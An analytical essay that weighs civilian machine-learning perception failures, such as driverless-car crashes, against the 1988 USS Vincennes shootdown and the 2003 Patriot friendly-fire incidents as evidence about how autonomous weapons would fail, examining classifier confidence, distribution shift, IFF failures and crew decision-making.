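# Civilian machine-learning perception failures and legacy air-defence accidents as evidence about autonomous weapons

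## The two kinds of evidence and how to compare them

Once a person activates it, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The public record contains few accidents with such weapons, so people debating how these weapons would fail usually cite accidents with older, partly automated air defences. In 1988 the USS Vincennes, an American warship with the Aegis combat system, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed nearly 300 people. In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot missile system shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18. Both systems identified aircraft using rules that engineers had written by hand.

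Newer targeting software often uses machine learning instead. Developers collect labelled examples, such as photographs of tanks and trucks, and an algorithm fits a statistical model to them. The best-known fatal accidents with machine learning happened on roads. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, and drivers using Tesla's driver-assistance software have had many collisions since 2016. The question is whether these civilian failures are better evidence than Vincennes and Patriot about how a machine-learning weapon would go wrong. The older cases are still the standard precedents. For example, *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy paper on military AI from Americans for Responsible Innovation, introduces autonomous weapons with a list that includes Aegis and Patriot.

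### The chain from sensor to action

A driverless car and an air-defence battery both turn sensor signals into physical action through much the same stages. They differ mainly in how engineers built them.

| Stage | Driverless car | Aegis and Patriot in the accidents |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Cameras, radar, often lidar (a laser range-finder) | Radar, radio replies from aircraft, electronic emissions |
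| Detection (is something there?) | Mostly learned | Hand-designed signal processing |
| Classification (what is it?) | Learned from labelled images | Written rules, or an operator applying similar criteria |
| Tracking (where has it been?) | Mostly conventional estimation | Conventional estimation |
| Prediction (where will it go?) | Mostly learned | Projection of the flight path |
| Decision | Written rules and learned planning, in varying mixtures | Written rules, with an operator's approval or veto |
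| Action | Brake, steer, accelerate | Launch a missile |

Air-defence systems work mainly with tracks, each a record of one object's position and movement over time. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, lists what Aegis and Patriot use to identify a track: its location, its speed, its electronic emissions and the result of IFF (identification friend or foe, a radio exchange by which an aircraft identifies itself to a radar). Operators can weigh this information themselves or leave the identification to the software. They can also leave the firing to it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by an Army engineering psychologist who had worked with Patriot on and off for more than 35 years, describes how the operator's role in firing depends on the mode. In semi-automatic mode an operator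 must authorise each engagement, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it.

*Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) describes a minimal driverless-car perception system with three modules. One finds obstacles in lidar data, another finds them in camera images, and the last merges the two lists. If the camera module mislabels a pedestrian and the merging module keeps the label, a planner that works correctly will still plan around the wrong object. Real systems, as Antonante and colleagues note, combine learned modules with conventional ones, so a driverless-car crash is not necessarily a failure of learned perception. In some newer driving systems, a single network turns video into driving commands, which makes the stages even harder to separate.

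### A written rule and a fitted model

Suppose an air-defence engineer wants to detect missiles that home in on radars. A simple rule would classify a track as hostile if it is fast, descending and heading for the radar. The code would compare three measurements with three cut-offs. A friendly jet returning to a nearby base may meet all three conditions, in which case the rule misclassifies it as hostile. Anyone with the code and the track data can reconstruct the error. An engineer might even spot the fault in advance by asking what else flies like that.

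A model trained on images has no line of code that states how to tell a truck from a tank. People label many thousands of pictures, and a training algorithm adjusts the model's numerical weights, often millions of them, until the outputs match the labels. The distinction is spread across those weights. Mary Cummings, a former Navy fighter pilot and now a professor at George Mason University, has also advised the US road-safety regulator. Her paper *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control* (2025) calls the rule-based approach symbolic and the trained one connectionist. An image classifier with fixed weights normally returns the same label for the same image, so her claim that a neural network gives a different output every time it runs, even on the same input, is too strong.

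A modest change in an image can change the label a model gives it. Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), an earlier essay by Cummings, reproduces a test in which a deep-learning model misidentified a school bus, a motor scooter and a fire engine in a 3D simulator when they were in unusual poses. Cummings points out that drivers rarely see a bus on its side, but vehicles at odd angles are normal on a battlefield.

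This is an instance of distribution shift, a difference between the data that developers trained a model on and the data it receives in use. Arnold and Toner (2021), in *AI Accidents*, warn that even a subtle but systematic difference makes malfunctions more likely. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) gives the example of a targeting model trained in forests that misidentifies vehicles in a desert. IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, also by Cummings, describes a fleet of cars that gets worse at detecting buses when it moves to a city with different buses. The network's code can run exactly as its programmers intended and still produce a wrong prediction, which makes the fault hard to notice from inside the system.

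One might hope that the model would at least report low confidence. It often doesn't, and the arithmetic explains why. A typical classifier computes a raw score for every label on its list and converts the scores into shares that add up to one, by the formula

p(label) = e^(score of that label) ÷ sum of e^(score) over all labels

A model with three labels might score an image 6 for tank, 2 for truck and 1 for bus. The share for tank is then e^6 ÷ (e^6 + e^2 + e^1), or about 98%. An image that resembles nothing in the training data might score −4, −8 and −9, and tank would still get about 98%, because only the gaps between the scores matter. The percentage measures how far tank leads the other labels. It doesn't measure whether any of them fits, and a plain classifier of this kind cannot output "none of these".

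Engineers can test a model's confidence scores on images they held back from training, and adjust the scores until answers with 90% confidence are right nine times in ten. The correction holds for images like those in the test, but may not hold after distribution shift, when the images differ from them. Cummings illustrates this problem with an imaginary drone that labels a truck as a tank with high confidence, and calls such errors very common in computer vision.

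### The argument for the driving cases

The case for preferring the road accidents has four premises.

1. Future weapons will use learned perception.
2. Learned perception fails in characteristic ways, such as confident mislabelling after distribution shift.
3. Driving accidents display those failures.
4. Accidents with rule-based systems do not.

The claim about future weapons is a forecast with some present support. Cummings (2026), in *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons*, says that the vast majority of AI in weapons still follows written rules, although developers are working hard to add neural networks. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2026) describes current military AI as mostly narrow tools that help people process data, including data for targeting, and says that drones still need a good deal of piloting. Reported exceptions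 include Russia's Lancet, a drone that crashes into its target. It has been widely used in Ukraine and reportedly has AI-based autonomous targeting.

The best numbers for the claim that driving accidents display failures of learned perception come from Cummings's own 2026 paper, which sorts self-driving car crashes in California in 2023 into four groups. Possible false detections, where the car braked for an obstacle that was not there and another vehicle hit it from behind, account for 50%. Missed objects account for 10%. The remaining 40% are planning failures: 33% followed unexpected actions by other road users, and 7% came from bad plans in scenes the car had sensed correctly.

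Even on this count, two in five crashes were not strictly perception failures. The 50% figure is also uncertain, because it is based on the pattern of the collision and nobody has established what causes the false detections. Cummings puts the share of rear-end strikes in crashes of human-driven cars at around 30%, and those drivers were not braking because of false detections by software. Some of the driverless cars' rear-end crashes presumably had ordinary causes too. The gap between 30% and 50% still suggests that false detections contribute, as do complaints of "phantom braking" in cars from many manufacturers.

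Patriot, a rule-based system, also performed badly outside the setting its logic was designed for, so the weakest premise is that rule-based accidents show nothing similar to distribution shift. Patriot had no training data, so it cannot have suffered distribution shift in the strict sense. But Hawley reports that the logic of its automatic mode came from Safeguard, an anti-missile system built to defend against a nuclear salvo at the edge of space. The Army then used that logic at lower altitudes, in crowded and ambiguous airspace, where misidentifying a track was much more likely. Hawley calls the result "brittle", a word Cummings also uses for deep learning.

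Failures in the older air-defence systems were easier to predict than those of learned classifiers. Hawley and his colleagues judged Patriot's automatic mode unsuitable against ordinary aircraft before the Army fielded the system in 1984, and the Army initially instructed crews not to use that mode. They could work out where the system would fail from what its logic did. Cummings wrote in 2019 that engineers do not know how to predict which images a learned classifier will get wrong.

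### Who cites which cases, and for what

Much of the literature draws lessons from the air-defence cases that have little to do with perception. Hawley says the Patriot lessons apply to newer automation, including self-driving cars, and rejects the idea that "that old stuff doesn't apply". Those lessons are mostly about the crews, who trusted the system naively, had too little training and could not stay alert for the one minute that mattered. He suggests that the technology may be the easiest part to fix. *Machine Failing* (2024) uses Vincennes and Patriot as evidence that accidents begin with how armed forces buy and develop software.

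Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, wrote the preface to Hawley's paper and draws on both kinds of accident. For *Artificial Stupidity*, a 2017 Breaking Defense article, he picked Patriot, the fatal Tesla crash of 2016 and the loss of Air France 447, an airliner whose autopilot disengaged over the Atlantic in 2009. In all three, the people in charge could not take over from the automation in time. In a later podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, he used cars only to illustrate how autonomy arrives step by step, and Patriot when discussing accidents. Kahn and colleagues also consider Tesla alongside Patriot and Aegis in a study of automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Whether the software learned its criteria or an engineer wrote them makes little difference to the study of that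 bias.

Writers can go wrong when they draw conclusions about machine learning from air-defence accidents. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, by the journalist Kelsey Atherton, carefully recounts the Tornado shootdown. By that account, the causes included Patriot's criteria for classifying targets, the rules for firing and a failure of IFF. None of these is a fault in a training set, so the shootdown doesn't support Atherton's claim that Patriot's difficulty in identifying targets illustrates the problem of getting accurate training data.

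Cummings argues explicitly for comparing autonomous weapons with self-driving cars. Armed forces do not share their performance problems, she says, while self-driving cars have produced a large body of data on AI in a safety-critical job, and both technologies rely heavily on computer vision. She also thinks car companies can learn from the military. In Axios' *What self-driving cars can learn from military drones* (2026), she says they should study the early mistakes of combat drones, because remote supervisors are now part of both operations. The International Committee of the Red Cross is more tentative, writing in *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in armed conflict* that civilian work on the safety of autonomous vehicles "may hold lessons" for armed conflict.

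Most objections start from the differences between war and business. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) argues that AI depends on plentiful data and many opportunities for training, whereas war is rare, confused and lawless. DSIAC's *A new take on modeling simulation for improved autonomy* says that autonomous vehicles operate inside fixed geographic limits, while military systems face far more unknowns, including an adversary whom developers often cannot model. Sullivan (2026), a law professor at West Point, does not discuss cars in *Military AI as 'Abnormal' Technology*, but the argument applies to them. Liability, outside scrutiny and costs that fall on the firm restrain civilian technology, and Sullivan finds these pressures weak or even reversed in armed forces.

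Much of the comparison holds despite these objections. If learned perception fails on mapped and heavily photographed streets, it will probably do no better in a war zone, where data are scarce. This inference assumes that the weapon's task is at least as hard as driving, but some military tasks are easier. A warship on open water, for example, is simpler to pick out than a pedestrian between parked cars. Cummings's 2019 essay makes a related point about the Tomahawk cruise missile, which matches the ground against stored digital scenes without machine learning and hits fixed, well-mapped targets more accurately than a pilot can. Sullivan's objection, by contrast, concerns whether anyone corrects the failures, not how they arise.

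### Five tests of an analogy

Five criteria determine how good an accident is as evidence about a machine-learning weapon, and the same accident can do well on some and badly on others.

1. Same mechanism. The software in the accident should have erred in the way the weapon's software would. A learned classifier that mislabels an unfamiliar object passes. A hand-written braking rule in the same car does not.
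2. Same task and same harmful error. A false alarm is a report of a hazard or target that is not there; a miss is a failure to report one that is. A miss can make a car run someone over, while a weapon that misses its target holds fire. False alarms make cars brake and weapons shoot, so designers have reason to set the threshold, the level of evidence at which the system acts, in different places.
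3. Same environment. This covers clutter, weather and the mix of objects in view, and also whether anyone is trying to fool the sensors, which is unusual on a road and routine in war.
4. Same human role. A driver with a foot near the brake, a missile crew with seconds to veto a launch and an officer approving a list of targets have different information and different amounts of time.
5. Quality of the record. US regulators require companies to report crashes that happen while some form of autonomy is engaged, although Cummings complains that the companies keep the lessons from one another. Military systems can be far more opaque. Of the software that Israel has used to generate targets in Gaza, Sullivan writes that outsiders cannot determine whether its outputs were valid.

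## The USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655, 1988

At 06:47 GMT on 3 July 1988, an Iran Air Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas in southern Iran on a short scheduled flight to Dubai. The Vincennes was 47 nautical miles away, fighting Iranian gunboats. Seven minutes later two of its missiles hit the airliner and killed all 290 people on board. The main source for those minutes is the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), known as the Fogarty report after the rear admiral who led the inquiry.

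Fogarty's team had the ship's data tapes, which held the position, speed, altitude and transponder code that Aegis had recorded for each aircraft. Roberts (1992), in *Reconstructing Combat Decisions*, points out that the ship taped its radio circuits but not its internal voice circuits. Most of the evidence of what the crew said to one another in the combat information center, the room where they sat at their consoles, therefore comes from memory.

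### How the airliner became an F-14

From takeoff to impact, the airliner's transponder replied with code 6760 in Mode III, which both civilian and military aircraft use. Aegis recorded that code throughout. But at about 06:50, the sailor supervising identification announced a reply with code 1100 in Mode II, which only military aircraft use. The crew had intelligence linking that code to Iranian F-14 fighters.

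Fogarty traced this error to a separate control box for IFF queries. The box received replies from only one distance at a time, which an operator had to set by hand. The supervisor selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas, then did not move the setting for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on. Bandar Abbas was also a military airfield, and the weather that day carried radio signals unusually far. The Mode II reply probably came from a military aircraft on the ground there. The main Aegis system never attached that reply to the airliner's track.

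The "F-14" label spread quickly as several people heard it over the internal circuit and a sailor typed it beside the track on one of the large screens. The officer in charge of air defence reported an inbound F-14 to the task force commander, who agreed that the ship could fire but told it to warn the aircraft first. Meanwhile, one of the ship's guns had jammed. The ship turned hard at 30 knots to aim the other, and books and loose equipment fell off the desks and consoles.

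The crew's picture of the airliner's altitude then parted from the tapes.

| Time (GMT) | Distance (nautical miles) | Altitude on the tapes (feet) | What the crew said, heard or later remembered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 06:50 | 34 | 6,160 | Identification supervisor announces a possible F-14 |
| 06:51 | 29 | 7,000 | One officer calls out that it may be a commercial aircraft; the captain raises a hand to acknowledge |
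| 06:52 | 20 | 10,000 | A radio warning gives the altitude as 10,000; two sailors later remember a descent |
| 06:53 | 14 | 12,000 | Air-defence officer hears repeated reports of falling altitude |
| 06:54 | 10 | 12,950 | Missiles launch; sailors remember altitudes between 6,000 and 10,000 |
| 06:54 | 8 | 13,500 | First missile hits |

The radio warnings are useful evidence because other ships could hear them. At 06:51 and 06:52, the sailors broadcasting them gave courses, speeds and altitudes that matched the tapes, so the correct numbers were available in the room.

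Some of the conflicting evidence dates from after the launch. One supervisor remembered the aircraft at 7,800 feet and six miles away, but Fogarty calculated that the wreck was at that altitude 33 seconds after the missile hit. The errors also persisted well after the battle. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compares the inquiry's findings with the first public statements by Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Crowe had said that the aircraft was diving, travelling at more than 500 miles an hour and outside its air corridor. In fact it was climbing, flying slower than that and inside the corridor.

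### The reused track number

One explanation for the reported descent is that somebody looked up the wrong aircraft. Ships in a group share their radar pictures over a data link and identify each aircraft by a four-digit track number. The Vincennes entered the airliner as 4474, and the USS Sides, a frigate about 18 miles away, entered it as 4131. Aegis matched the two entries, kept 4131 and released 4474 for reuse, without alerting the operators.

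Dotterway's master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems* (1992), reconstructs what may have happened next. Another American ship gave the number 4474 to a Navy A-6 attack aircraft that was descending over the Gulf of Oman. When the airliner was about 20 miles from the Vincennes, Captain Will Rogers asked, "What is 4474 doing?" An operator typed in the old number instead of selecting the airliner's symbol on the screen. The console displayed the A-6's data, and the captain heard that the contact was descending at about 450 knots.

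*The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), written by the director of the Navy's history office, presents this explanation as fact. A later Naval Postgraduate School article, *The Vicennes incident*, calls it "one possible explanation", which is closer to what the evidence supports.

The tapes confirm part of this account. At 06:52 someone at a console selected track 4474 for five seconds. By then the number belonged to an aircraft 110 miles away in a different direction, flying at 11,900 feet and 448 knots. Fogarty's report concludes that no track-number mix-up occurred, on the grounds that 4131 never referred to two aircraft, but this doesn't rule out confusion over 4474.

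The evidence that this five-second look caused the reports of a descent is much weaker. The account of the captain's question and the answer comes from Rogers, whom Dotterway interviewed years later and who had an obvious interest in an explanation that cleared the crew. The timing is also a problem, because track 4474 disappeared from the ship's system forty seconds after the operator selected it. According to the Fogarty report, the altitudes reaching Rogers were still correct until about 06:53:45, by which time the A-6's data had gone. The operators who reported a descent after that cannot have been reading the A-6's altitude.

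Dotterway also plotted 18 altitudes that crew members remembered and separated those close to the tapes from those far off. The altitudes close to the tapes rise and the others fall, which she takes as a sign of two aircraft. But the airliner was climbing, so any memories chosen because they match the tapes will also show a climb, and the rest may be mistakes. At most, the reused number explains one wrong report that others then repeated.

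The technical dispute has never been fully settled. Reuben Pitts led the analysis of the Aegis data for the inquiry. A notice from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (2009) for a talk by Pitts describes much of what has been written about the shootdown as incorrect, but does not identify which accounts are wrong.

### Misreading under stress

The official explanation is that Aegis measured the airliner correctly and people misread or misreported the result. Time magazine published this explanation before the report came out, citing Pentagon sources who said that overwrought sailors had misread the radar data.

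Most of the altitude reports came from one sailor, the tactical information coordinator. According to General George Crist, who headed US Central Command and reviewed the Fogarty report, the coordinator said the aircraft was losing 1,000 feet per mile. The tapes recorded it gaining about 300 feet per mile over the last ten miles before launch. The coordinator's own console would have shown the climb. The air-defence officer had a similar readout in view but did not check it before passing the reports to Rogers, and later testified, "I had no reason to doubt them."

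A Navy medical team suggested that the coordinator was affected by "scenario fulfillment", unconsciously distorting the evidence to fit a belief that the contact was an attacking F-14. Fogarty also proposed a simpler explanation. Distance and altitude appeared on the same readout, and the distance really was falling, so the coordinator may have swapped the two numbers or called out distances that others took for altitudes.

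Rogers objected that several people at separate consoles could hardly have made the same mistake. Roberts reproduces a passage from the medical team's report, quoted in Rogers's memoir, that calls a shared misperception by five or more people "highly implausible". This objection would be strong if the operators had reached their conclusions independently, but they were listening to the same voice circuits, and Crowe noted that it was unclear whether the sailors who supported the coordinator had formed their own view. A few confident announcements could have shaped what all of them later remembered seeing.

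Roberts makes a better objection. The inquiry wrote only that stress "may have played a major role". Five psychologists then told Congress that stress had clearly contributed, but they were relying on their reading of the report and its endorsements. The research funding that followed paid for studies that cited Vincennes as an example of stress affecting decisions.

The best evidence of how strongly expectation can affect judgement comes from the frigate Sides. Its operators saw the same climb and a civilian transponder code, and one of them judged the contact to be a pilgrim flight. The captain, David Carlson, knew that the Vincennes had called it an F-14 but decided it was no threat. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, he saw that the contact, track 4131, had not behaved like a combat aircraft. According to Cox, Carlson assumed that the Vincennes had a better picture and did not pass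 on his assessment. The two ships reached different conclusions from similar data, although the comparison is imperfect because the Sides was not in a gunfight and the airliner was not heading straight for it.

### The design of the displays

Jeffrey Ding's *Machine Failing* looks for the causes in the 1970s, when the contractor RCA was developing Aegis. Matt Jaffe, an RCA engineer who had served on ships with forerunners of the system, pressed for an indicator showing how fast an aircraft was gaining or losing altitude. RCA did not include one, so operators had to compare successive altitudes in their heads, on paper or with a calculator.

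Ding blames the "waterfall" method of development, in which engineers fix the requirements at the start and users have little say until testing. Jaffe recalls that the Navy reviewed the software requirements in a single meeting of a few hours. The General Accounting Office, which audits the US government, also criticised the tests of Aegis, partly because crews could guess the direction and timing of the simulated attacks. Its report came out three weeks after the shootdown but used interviews conducted beforehand, so hindsight had little influence on that criticism.

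The official record supports Ding on the displays, even though the inquiry found that Aegis "functioned as designed". The large screens could show an aircraft's position, course and speed but not its current altitude. One screen showed the 20-mile-wide air corridor as a single line, and Rogers treated the airliner's position three or four miles from the centre as suspicious. The IFF box did not follow the aircraft its operator had selected. Fogarty asked the Navy to look at showing altitude on the large screens and making the IFF box follow the selected track. Crowe wanted the Navy to consider a display showing whether a contact was climbing or descending, much like the aid Jaffe had requested.

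Ding's broader claim, that the waterfall method produced these faults, rests mainly on Jaffe's recollections and on general criticism of the programme. Another method might have led to the same screens. Jaffe's indicator would not have prevented the IFF error, which had already led the crew to identify the airliner as an F-14. On a small readout, an officer who wasn't looking there would have missed the indicator, but on a large screen it might have exposed the false reports.

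Rogers might have fired even if the altitude reports had been correct. Crowe thought the reports probably did not decide the matter, because the aircraft was approaching from a military airfield during a battle and did not answer warnings. Crist, however, thought that the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have attacked if the Aegis data had been his only source of information. Stress and poor displays can both explain the mistakes, because people under stress made them and the displays made them easier to make and harder to catch.

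### Vincennes on the five tests

The Vincennes shootdown is weak evidence about how hand-written classification rules fail, and weaker evidence about how learned models fail, because no software misclassified the airliner. One operator entered it as "unknown, assumed enemy" and another tagged it as an F-14. Crowe stressed that Aegis had never been sold as able to identify types of aircraft. The system automatically and correctly merged tracks 4474 and 4131, although the change of number may have confused the crew. The case is also a poor example of automation bias, since the air-defence officer trusted shipmates over the computer's data.

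The task and the harmful error are closer to those of an autonomous weapon. The crew had to decide whether an approaching aircraft was hostile, and they killed civilians when they mistook an airliner for a hostile aircraft.

The Vincennes operated in conditions closer to future combat than those on any road, with gunfire, mixed civilian and military traffic and fear of deception. Crowe argued that an attacker might use a civilian transponder code and hide in an air corridor. On that reasoning, neither the airliner's code nor its position in a corridor could show the crew that it was not a threat.

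The crew's role resembles that of people who approve a weapon's attacks or the targets proposed by a decision-support system. Rogers had less than four minutes between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire, and was occupied with the gunboats for most of that time. The "F-14" tag on the screen did not show that it came from a momentary signal. An officer who sees a learned classifier's label without the evidence behind it would face the same difficulty, so the lessons about displays and expectation apply whether or not the software uses machine learning. A weapon that fires without human approval avoids this source of error, but it also removes the chance for someone to warn that the target might be an airliner.

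The record is unusually good for a military accident, with tapes, testimony and a published inquiry, but it has important gaps. Analysts could not recover the console actions of Rogers or the air-defence officer. Cox adds that the version first released to the public omitted that the Vincennes was in Iranian territorial waters.

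## The Patriot friendly-fire shootdowns, 2003

In the two Patriot shootdowns of 2003, software misidentified the aircraft, whereas the Vincennes crew had misidentified the airliner themselves. A battery in Kuwait shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado that Patriot had labelled as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on a radar. Ten days later, Patriot missiles fired at a supposed Iraqi ballistic missile destroyed a US Navy F/A-18. There was no Iraqi missile in either case, and the two shootdowns killed three airmen.

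According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, Patriot's job in the invasion was to stop ballistic missiles, and batteries could also fire at anti-radiation missiles in self-defence. Shooting at aircraft was not part of the job, so in principle a friendly jet was safe as long as the software labelled it as an aircraft.

### How Patriot labelled a track

A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station and several launchers. The radar follows an object, and the software compares its flight profile and other characteristics, including whether it answers an IFF query, with stored criteria for hostile missiles. If the object meets the criteria for a type of missile, the symbol for that type appears on the operators' screens in the control station.

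The label determined what the crew could do next. A battery could fire at an anti-radiation missile on its own authority. Ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to manage each step of an engagement, so crews set Patriot to automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator intervenes.

The Army at first told Patriot crews not to use automatic mode. Hawley dates the shift towards using it to the 1991 Gulf War, when Patriot first engaged Iraqi Scud missiles automatically. There were anecdotal reports of close calls with friendly aircraft in that war too. The Army was nevertheless pleased with Patriot and kept relying on automatic mode, and it later cut training and used less experienced crews. In automatic mode, operators had few ways to influence an engagement under way, though they could still abort a missile in flight.

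### The Tornado

The Tornado was the second of a pair returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem, an air base in Kuwait. Some sources date the shootdown to 22 March and others to 23 March because the missile hit at 23:48 GMT on 22 March, which was 02:48 on 23 March in Kuwait. Both times come from the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the RAF's Board of Inquiry.

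The Tornado's pilot had just begun to descend towards the base and was slightly below 18,000 feet. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They sent an IFF query, got no answer and fired. Both men aboard the Tornado died instantly.

The Board of Inquiry found eight contributory factors, starting with the classification criteria. Engineers had based these on the many anti-radiation missiles available around the world, making them so broad that a jet starting its descent into Ali Al Salem met them. The Board thought the criteria should have been "much tauter" and based on the known threat from Iraq, although broad criteria lower the risk of missing an unfamiliar missile.

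A working IFF would have saved the Tornado, however broad the criteria were. Coalition aircraft used an unencrypted code called Mode 1 and an encrypted one called Mode 4. The battery could send Mode 4 queries, but the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display. Ground crew had checked the IFF before engine start, but there is no firm evidence that it answered any query during the mission. The battery had not loaded the Mode 1 codes, which the Board also counted as a factor, although a power failure might well have disabled Mode 1 too.

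The US and British governments stressed different causes. In American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), officials at US Central Command (CENTCOM) attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder. Caplin (2004), the minister who reported the Board's findings to Parliament, also listed the wide criteria for identifying missiles and the weak rules of engagement. The British account is more convincing, because treating a missing IFF reply as a sign of a missile is risky if friendly aircraft often fail to reply. The Defense Science Board found that Mode 4 IFF had performed "very poorly" in Iraq, as it had in many training exercises.

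The crew's own check was also not fully independent, because the lack of an IFF reply was already among the criteria for a hostile missile and another query could only get the same result. They had very little other information that could have helped them catch the error. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. They could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, and they could not see the wider air picture. The Board thought a better picture would have made them more likely to identify the Tornado as friendly.

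The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. If they had waited, the Tornado's path would have changed and the software would probably have reclassified it. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had not focused on teaching them to identify false alarms. The Tornado's pilot was also following procedure, flying at the published speed and height for a return to base. The planners who wrote that procedure had not allowed for the position of the Patriot batteries.

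### The F/A-18

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders left Patriot in automatic mode but had the batteries put their launchers on standby, so that someone would check the target again before a missile was fired. Hawley describes how this arrangement failed on 2 April. The software reported a ballistic missile, and the tactical director at the battalion's command centre gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that the batteries should prepare. The batteries were still in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so by his account the first available launcher fired without anyone deciding to shoot.

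CENTCOM's account includes a human decision to fire. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), which draws on CENTCOM's summary, reports that two F/A-18s were near Karbala, returning to the carrier Kitty Hawk. A Patriot battery mistook one for a missile and told the command centre, which also labelled it a missile. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, made the same mistake and concluded that it was under attack. The matching reports made everyone more confident that the jet was a missile, and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles, which killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

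*Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004), a report for the Texas station CBS 11 News, supports Hawley's account of the order. Its unnamed sources said that an officer told the second battery, Echo, to bring up its launchers, and that this set off an automated launch. The missiles launched before anyone could check the data to see whether the target was moving at the speed of a missile or an aircraft.

The accounts also disagree about whether the track came from a real object, which matters for any comparison with machine learning. If CENTCOM is right, the radars detected an object and the system or its operators misclassified it. In Hawley's account, the failure was in detection, because radar interference created a false track. The interceptor, which uses its own seeker near the end of its flight, would then have looked for a ballistic missile and found White's jet instead.

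*Machine Failing* describes a mechanism that fits parts of both accounts. When several Patriot radars positioned close together tracked the same aircraft, their pulses could produce a false ballistic trajectory, or "ghost track". If this happened in White's case, the track came from the jet but did not match its flight path.

The same mechanism might explain why the batteries agreed. Riggs's sources said the symbol indicated that several batteries were tracking the missile, and that it looked unlike any false track the crew had seen. So the crew had some reason to believe the track was real. But if the radars were jointly creating the error, their agreement did not confirm that the missile was real.

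False tracks had been appearing for weeks. Riggs, who was embedded with the battalion in Kuwait before the invasion, was present when soldiers saw the symbol for an incoming ballistic missile. An employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, yelled at them not to shoot. The soldiers said they had come close to shooting down a Navy F-18. According to an internal Army report that Riggs quotes, a battery in Jordan had also experienced false tracks before the war, but Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait never received the information.

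According to Riggs's sources, the other F/A-18 was nearly shot down the same night. It too appeared as a ballistic missile on the screens of a battery about 100 miles further south. The officers there had more time, and they waited to examine the flight data despite orders to launch. The next day, Echo's radar displayed fifteen ballistic missiles at once. Echo's officers had the authority to fire but didn't, because they no longer trusted the system.

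These accounts are hard to verify because, according to Riggs, none of the battalion's data recorders were working. His sources were also unreliable on at least one point, since they said the Tornado had appeared as a cruise missile, which the Board of Inquiry contradicts. The aftermath is unclear too. CENTCOM announced that nobody would be punished, but Hawley says an Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director for not aborting the engagement after launch. Both may be true if senior officers overruled the board. Hawley thought the reprimand was unwarranted and the reasoning behind it was obvious hindsight.

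### Two shootdowns in 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board explained the shootdowns partly by the number of friendly aircraft in the sky. In 30 days the coalition flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, a ratio the Board rounds to 4,000 friendly flights per enemy missile. With about 60 Patriot units deployed, the Board put the possible observations of friendly aircraft in the millions, so even a very rare error could lead to a shootdown. Multiplying 41,000 sorties by 60 units gives about 2.5 million, but that assumes every unit could see every flight, and the real number of observations is unknown.

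When real missiles are rare, most of the alarms a Patriot crew receives can be false even if the software seldom errs. To illustrate with an invented error rate, suppose Patriot observed friendly aircraft two million times and mislabelled one in 100,000 as a missile. It would raise 20 false alarms alongside nine for real missiles, so about two alarms in three would be false. The same arithmetic applies to a learned classifier.

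Patriot's record looks much better measured per flight than per engagement. It shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 flights, or about one in 20,000. But Hawley counts 11 engagements in the war, of which two, or 18%, destroyed friendly aircraft. *Machine Failing* gets 25% by including a third incident, in which a Patriot radar locked on to a US F-16 and the pilot fired a missile at the battery. The pilot misidentified the target in that case, so the incident counts as friendly fire but not as a wrong launch by Patriot.

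None of these figures is the software's error rate, because the shootdowns include only the errors that nobody stopped. Riggs reported hundreds of false missile tracks, nearly all of which must have ended without a launch.

### Readable criteria and learned boundaries

Patriot is a much better precedent than Vincennes for a machine-learning weapon, because its classifier encountered a case its designers had not provided for. The Defense Science Board described a largely automatic system that was suited to heavy missile attacks and poorly matched to the conditions in Iraq. Many friendly jets were flying there, and the system's criteria made no allowance for one that was descending with a failed IFF (identification friend or foe) system. The screen showed the misclassified jet as an ordinary missile symbol. The crew had a minute to decide and little other information, and they fired.

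Using a trained model instead of the written criteria would not necessarily have changed this sequence. If developers had trained the model on anti-radiation missiles from around the world, with few examples of returning jets, its missile category could have been just as broad. The crew would still have lacked a wider picture of the airspace.

Events after 2003 also support the comparison. The Army increased oversight of firing decisions, added similar incidents to its training and taught crews to question the system's labels. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar incidents still occurred in tests of new Patriot software, particularly when unexpected events put operators in situations they had not trained for. Fixing one known confusion did not remove the general weakness, as is also common with learned models.

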